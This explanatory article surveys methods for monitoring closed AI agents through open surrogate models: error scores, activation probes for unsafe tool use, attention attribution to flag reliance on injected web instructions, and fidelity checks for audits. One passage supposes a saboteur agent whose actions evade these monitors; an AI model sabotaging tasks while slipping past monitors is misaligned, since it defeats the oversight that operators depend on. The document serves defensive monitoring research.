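| Test | Typical mistake | Verdict | Teacher forcing | Tool choice | Agent's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | The action as a whole | 0.894 | – | – | 0.788 |
| BFCL, basic tasks | The action as a whole | 0.733 | 0.633 | – | 0.703 |
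| NESTFUL | A wrong value | 0.594 | 0.643 | – | 0.620 |
| BFCL, missing parameter | A wrong value | 0.517 | 0.573 | – | 0.528 |
| BFCL, missing function | The wrong function | 0.592 | – | 0.681 | 0.624 |

An operator who doesn't know which mistakes to expect can average the rankings the scores produce. Across the tests, the average was never more than 0.019 below the best available score, while either the verdict or teacher forcing alone could fall short of it by 0.17 or more.

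The surrogate's largest lead came on hard programming problems, where its verdict separated correct from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. That test had only 139 solutions and used a much larger surrogate than the other tests. Over five other datasets with 2,439 actions, a smaller surrogate's verdict led by only 0.022. The surrogate therefore helps most where the agent is confident in wrong answers, and adds little where the agent's stated confidence is already a good guide to whether it is right.

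### When resampling fails

A customer who sees only the agent's text can instead run the agent several times and treat disagreement as a warning. Zhao and colleagues sampled each action five times. Two agents from a closed frontier family repeated the same call 94–96% of the time, and agreement among the samples had an AUROC of only 0.57–0.62. The surrogate's teacher-forcing and request-PMI scores reached 0.72–0.77 on the same agents.

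Resampling fails here because nearly all the scores tie. Suppose the five calls all match in 98% of cases where the agent is right and 80% of cases where it is wrong. Disagreement is then ten times as common among wrong actions, but most pairs of one right and one wrong action still have the same score, and the AUROC is about 0.59. More samples would break few of these ties, because the agent consistently repeats its mistakes.

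Whether resampling fails depends on the agent. On a more variable open-weight model family, resampling reached 0.76–0.81, and the surrogate did not clearly beat it. Resampling requires five runs of the agent, while the surrogate reads an action the agent has already produced. On one GPU, a surrogate with 14 billion parameters took 123–159 milliseconds per action. A model of that size was as good as the 32-billion-parameter one for teacher forcing but usually worse at giving verdicts.

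Zhao and colleagues also gave the agent the surrogate's score with each tool result. On a test of shell commands, the agent completed 52% of tasks, up from 40%, and replacing the scores with random numbers gave no reliable gain. On AppWorld it completed 73%, up from 60%, but random numbers worked just as well. Failed steps in AppWorld usually produce an error message, so the agent probably needed only a reminder to look again.

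A likely action isn't always correct. When the right call needs an unusual value, the surrogate may score a common but wrong value higher, so a high score indicates a mistake. The operator needs labelled examples to learn whether high values of each score indicate correct calls or mistakes. More importantly, these experiments tested for errors, not bad intent. A saboteur that chooses an action consistent with the request may score as well as an honest agent.

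### Reading the surrogate's activations

A text-only customer can also train a probe on the surrogate's activations. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) found that these activations can contain judgments missing from the surrogate's verdict.

One test used pairs of transcripts with identical messages and an identical final action, but in the unsafe version, the description of the tool that the agent called was missing information. Three guard models gave the unsafe version the higher "unsafe" score no more often than chance, and sometimes less often. The same guards ranked over 70% of pairs correctly when one transcript contained openly harmful content.

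The researchers then examined the guards' activations. At each layer, they subtracted the average for safe transcripts from the average for unsafe ones, and scored other transcripts by how far they lay in that direction. At the best layer, this ranked up to 94% of the tool pairs correctly in the guards and up to 98% in general-purpose models. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and faded towards the last one, which produces the verdict. When the researchers removed the same information from the description of a tool that the agent never called, the ranking fell to about chance, so the scores didn't just reflect a shorter description.

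The direction for openly harmful content was nearly at right angles to the one for unsafe tool use, so a probe trained only on harmful content would detect unsafe tool use poorly, even in the same model.

Jiao and Anderson next trained probes on labelled agent transcripts from six benchmarks, using the activations of an unmodified Qwen3-4B. The scores in the table are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe transcripts.

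| Monitor | Average, probes trained on all six benchmarks | Average, each benchmark left out of training in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Best guard, AgentDoG 4B | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| Linear probe, one layer | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Probe combining several layers | 86.2 | 65.7 |

The probes were faster than any of the guards and scored far higher on familiar benchmarks, but they lost most of that lead on unfamiliar ones. The drop was largest on TraceSafe, the benchmark that supplied the tool pairs, where the multi-layer probe fell from 86.5 to 48.3, about level with Llama Guard 3. A customer who wants to use this method should plan to label transcripts from their own agents. The researchers trained the probes on about 5,700 transcripts.

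*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a surrogate model's attention to find out which parts of a prompt affected the output. This helps a program decide whether an agent's action depends on untrusted material, such as a web page that may contain hidden instructions. Sightline runs the recorded prompt and output through the surrogate once and measures the attention from the output to each part of the prompt. Because models also attend to text they don't use, Sightline learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use.

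The researchers tested surrogates by treating some open models as closed and reading their calls through a different model. The surrogate was about as accurate as the models' own attention and needed no labels from them. In a test of agent security, Sightline removed about half of the unnecessary warnings about untrusted material and let no attack through.

A surrogate suits this task because the correct label is largely visible in the text. Xu and colleagues count part of a prompt as used if the output visibly reflects it, for example by copying it or containing a decision determined by it. They also prove that, to first order, information from the prompt can reach a transformer's output only through attention. But the proof applies only to the model whose attention is measured, so the evidence that a surrogate works for a closed model comes from the experiment.

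### Models that agree on answers but not on reasons

A surrogate used to judge an action must be right about the action, but one used to explain a closed model's decision must decide for the same reasons as that model, which is much harder to establish. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of agreement across 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

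Their main test used yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, they computed a model's log-odds, the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other:

ℓ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

They then removed one sentence at a time from the prompt and recorded the change in ℓ, which shows how much the model relied on that sentence. Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation (r²) between two models' values of ℓ, and attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between their changes in ℓ.

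Suppose two models both answer "yes" with log-odds of 3. Removing the first sentence of the input lowers the first model's log-odds to 0.5 and the second model's to 2.8. Removing the second sentence instead lowers the first model's to 2.8 and the second model's to 0.5. The models give the same answer with the same confidence, but they rely on different sentences.

| Pairs compared | Prediction fidelity (median r²) | Attribution fidelity (median r²) |
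|---|---|---|
| All 11 models | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| An open model and a closed one | 0.669 | 0.404 |

The agreement on predictions in the first column is inflated, because two capable models both give high log-odds when the true answer is "yes" and low ones when it is "no". That alone produces a high correlation. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, r² was 0.66 over all questions, but only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups of questions that share a true answer. With the true answer held fixed, the gap between prediction and attribution fidelity narrowed, and it reversed on questions that both models answered correctly. Attribution fidelity, in the second column, is low in any case.

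An auditor cannot establish whether a closed model's credit decisions depend on gender by examining an open model. Even if the two models make similar decisions, the open one might ignore gender while the closed one relies on it. If the API returns log-probabilities, the auditor can change the applications and measure the closed model's response directly.

Examining the surrogate's internals doesn't solve this. Chlenski and colleagues found that open models distribute their attention very similarly, with a median r² of 0.90, but the attention in one model explained less than 1% of the variation in how another's log-odds changed when sentences were removed. *Sightline* gets good results from a surrogate's attention, but it uses that attention differently. Xu and colleagues learned which attention patterns matter, while Chlenski and colleagues combined attention into one number per sentence.

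They also measured different things. Removing a sentence may not change the output if another sentence repeats it, even though the output reflects what the removed sentence says. A surrogate's attention can therefore show that an answer draws on a particular passage but poorly predict how the closed model would have answered without it.

Before relying on a surrogate for explanations, an auditor should check its attribution fidelity on the specific closed model and task. The check requires log-probabilities for the possible answers, which a short top-k list usually includes. Chlenski and colleagues left out Claude and GPT-5 because neither returned log-probabilities. Customers of models that don't return them have the most use for a surrogate but can't check it this way.
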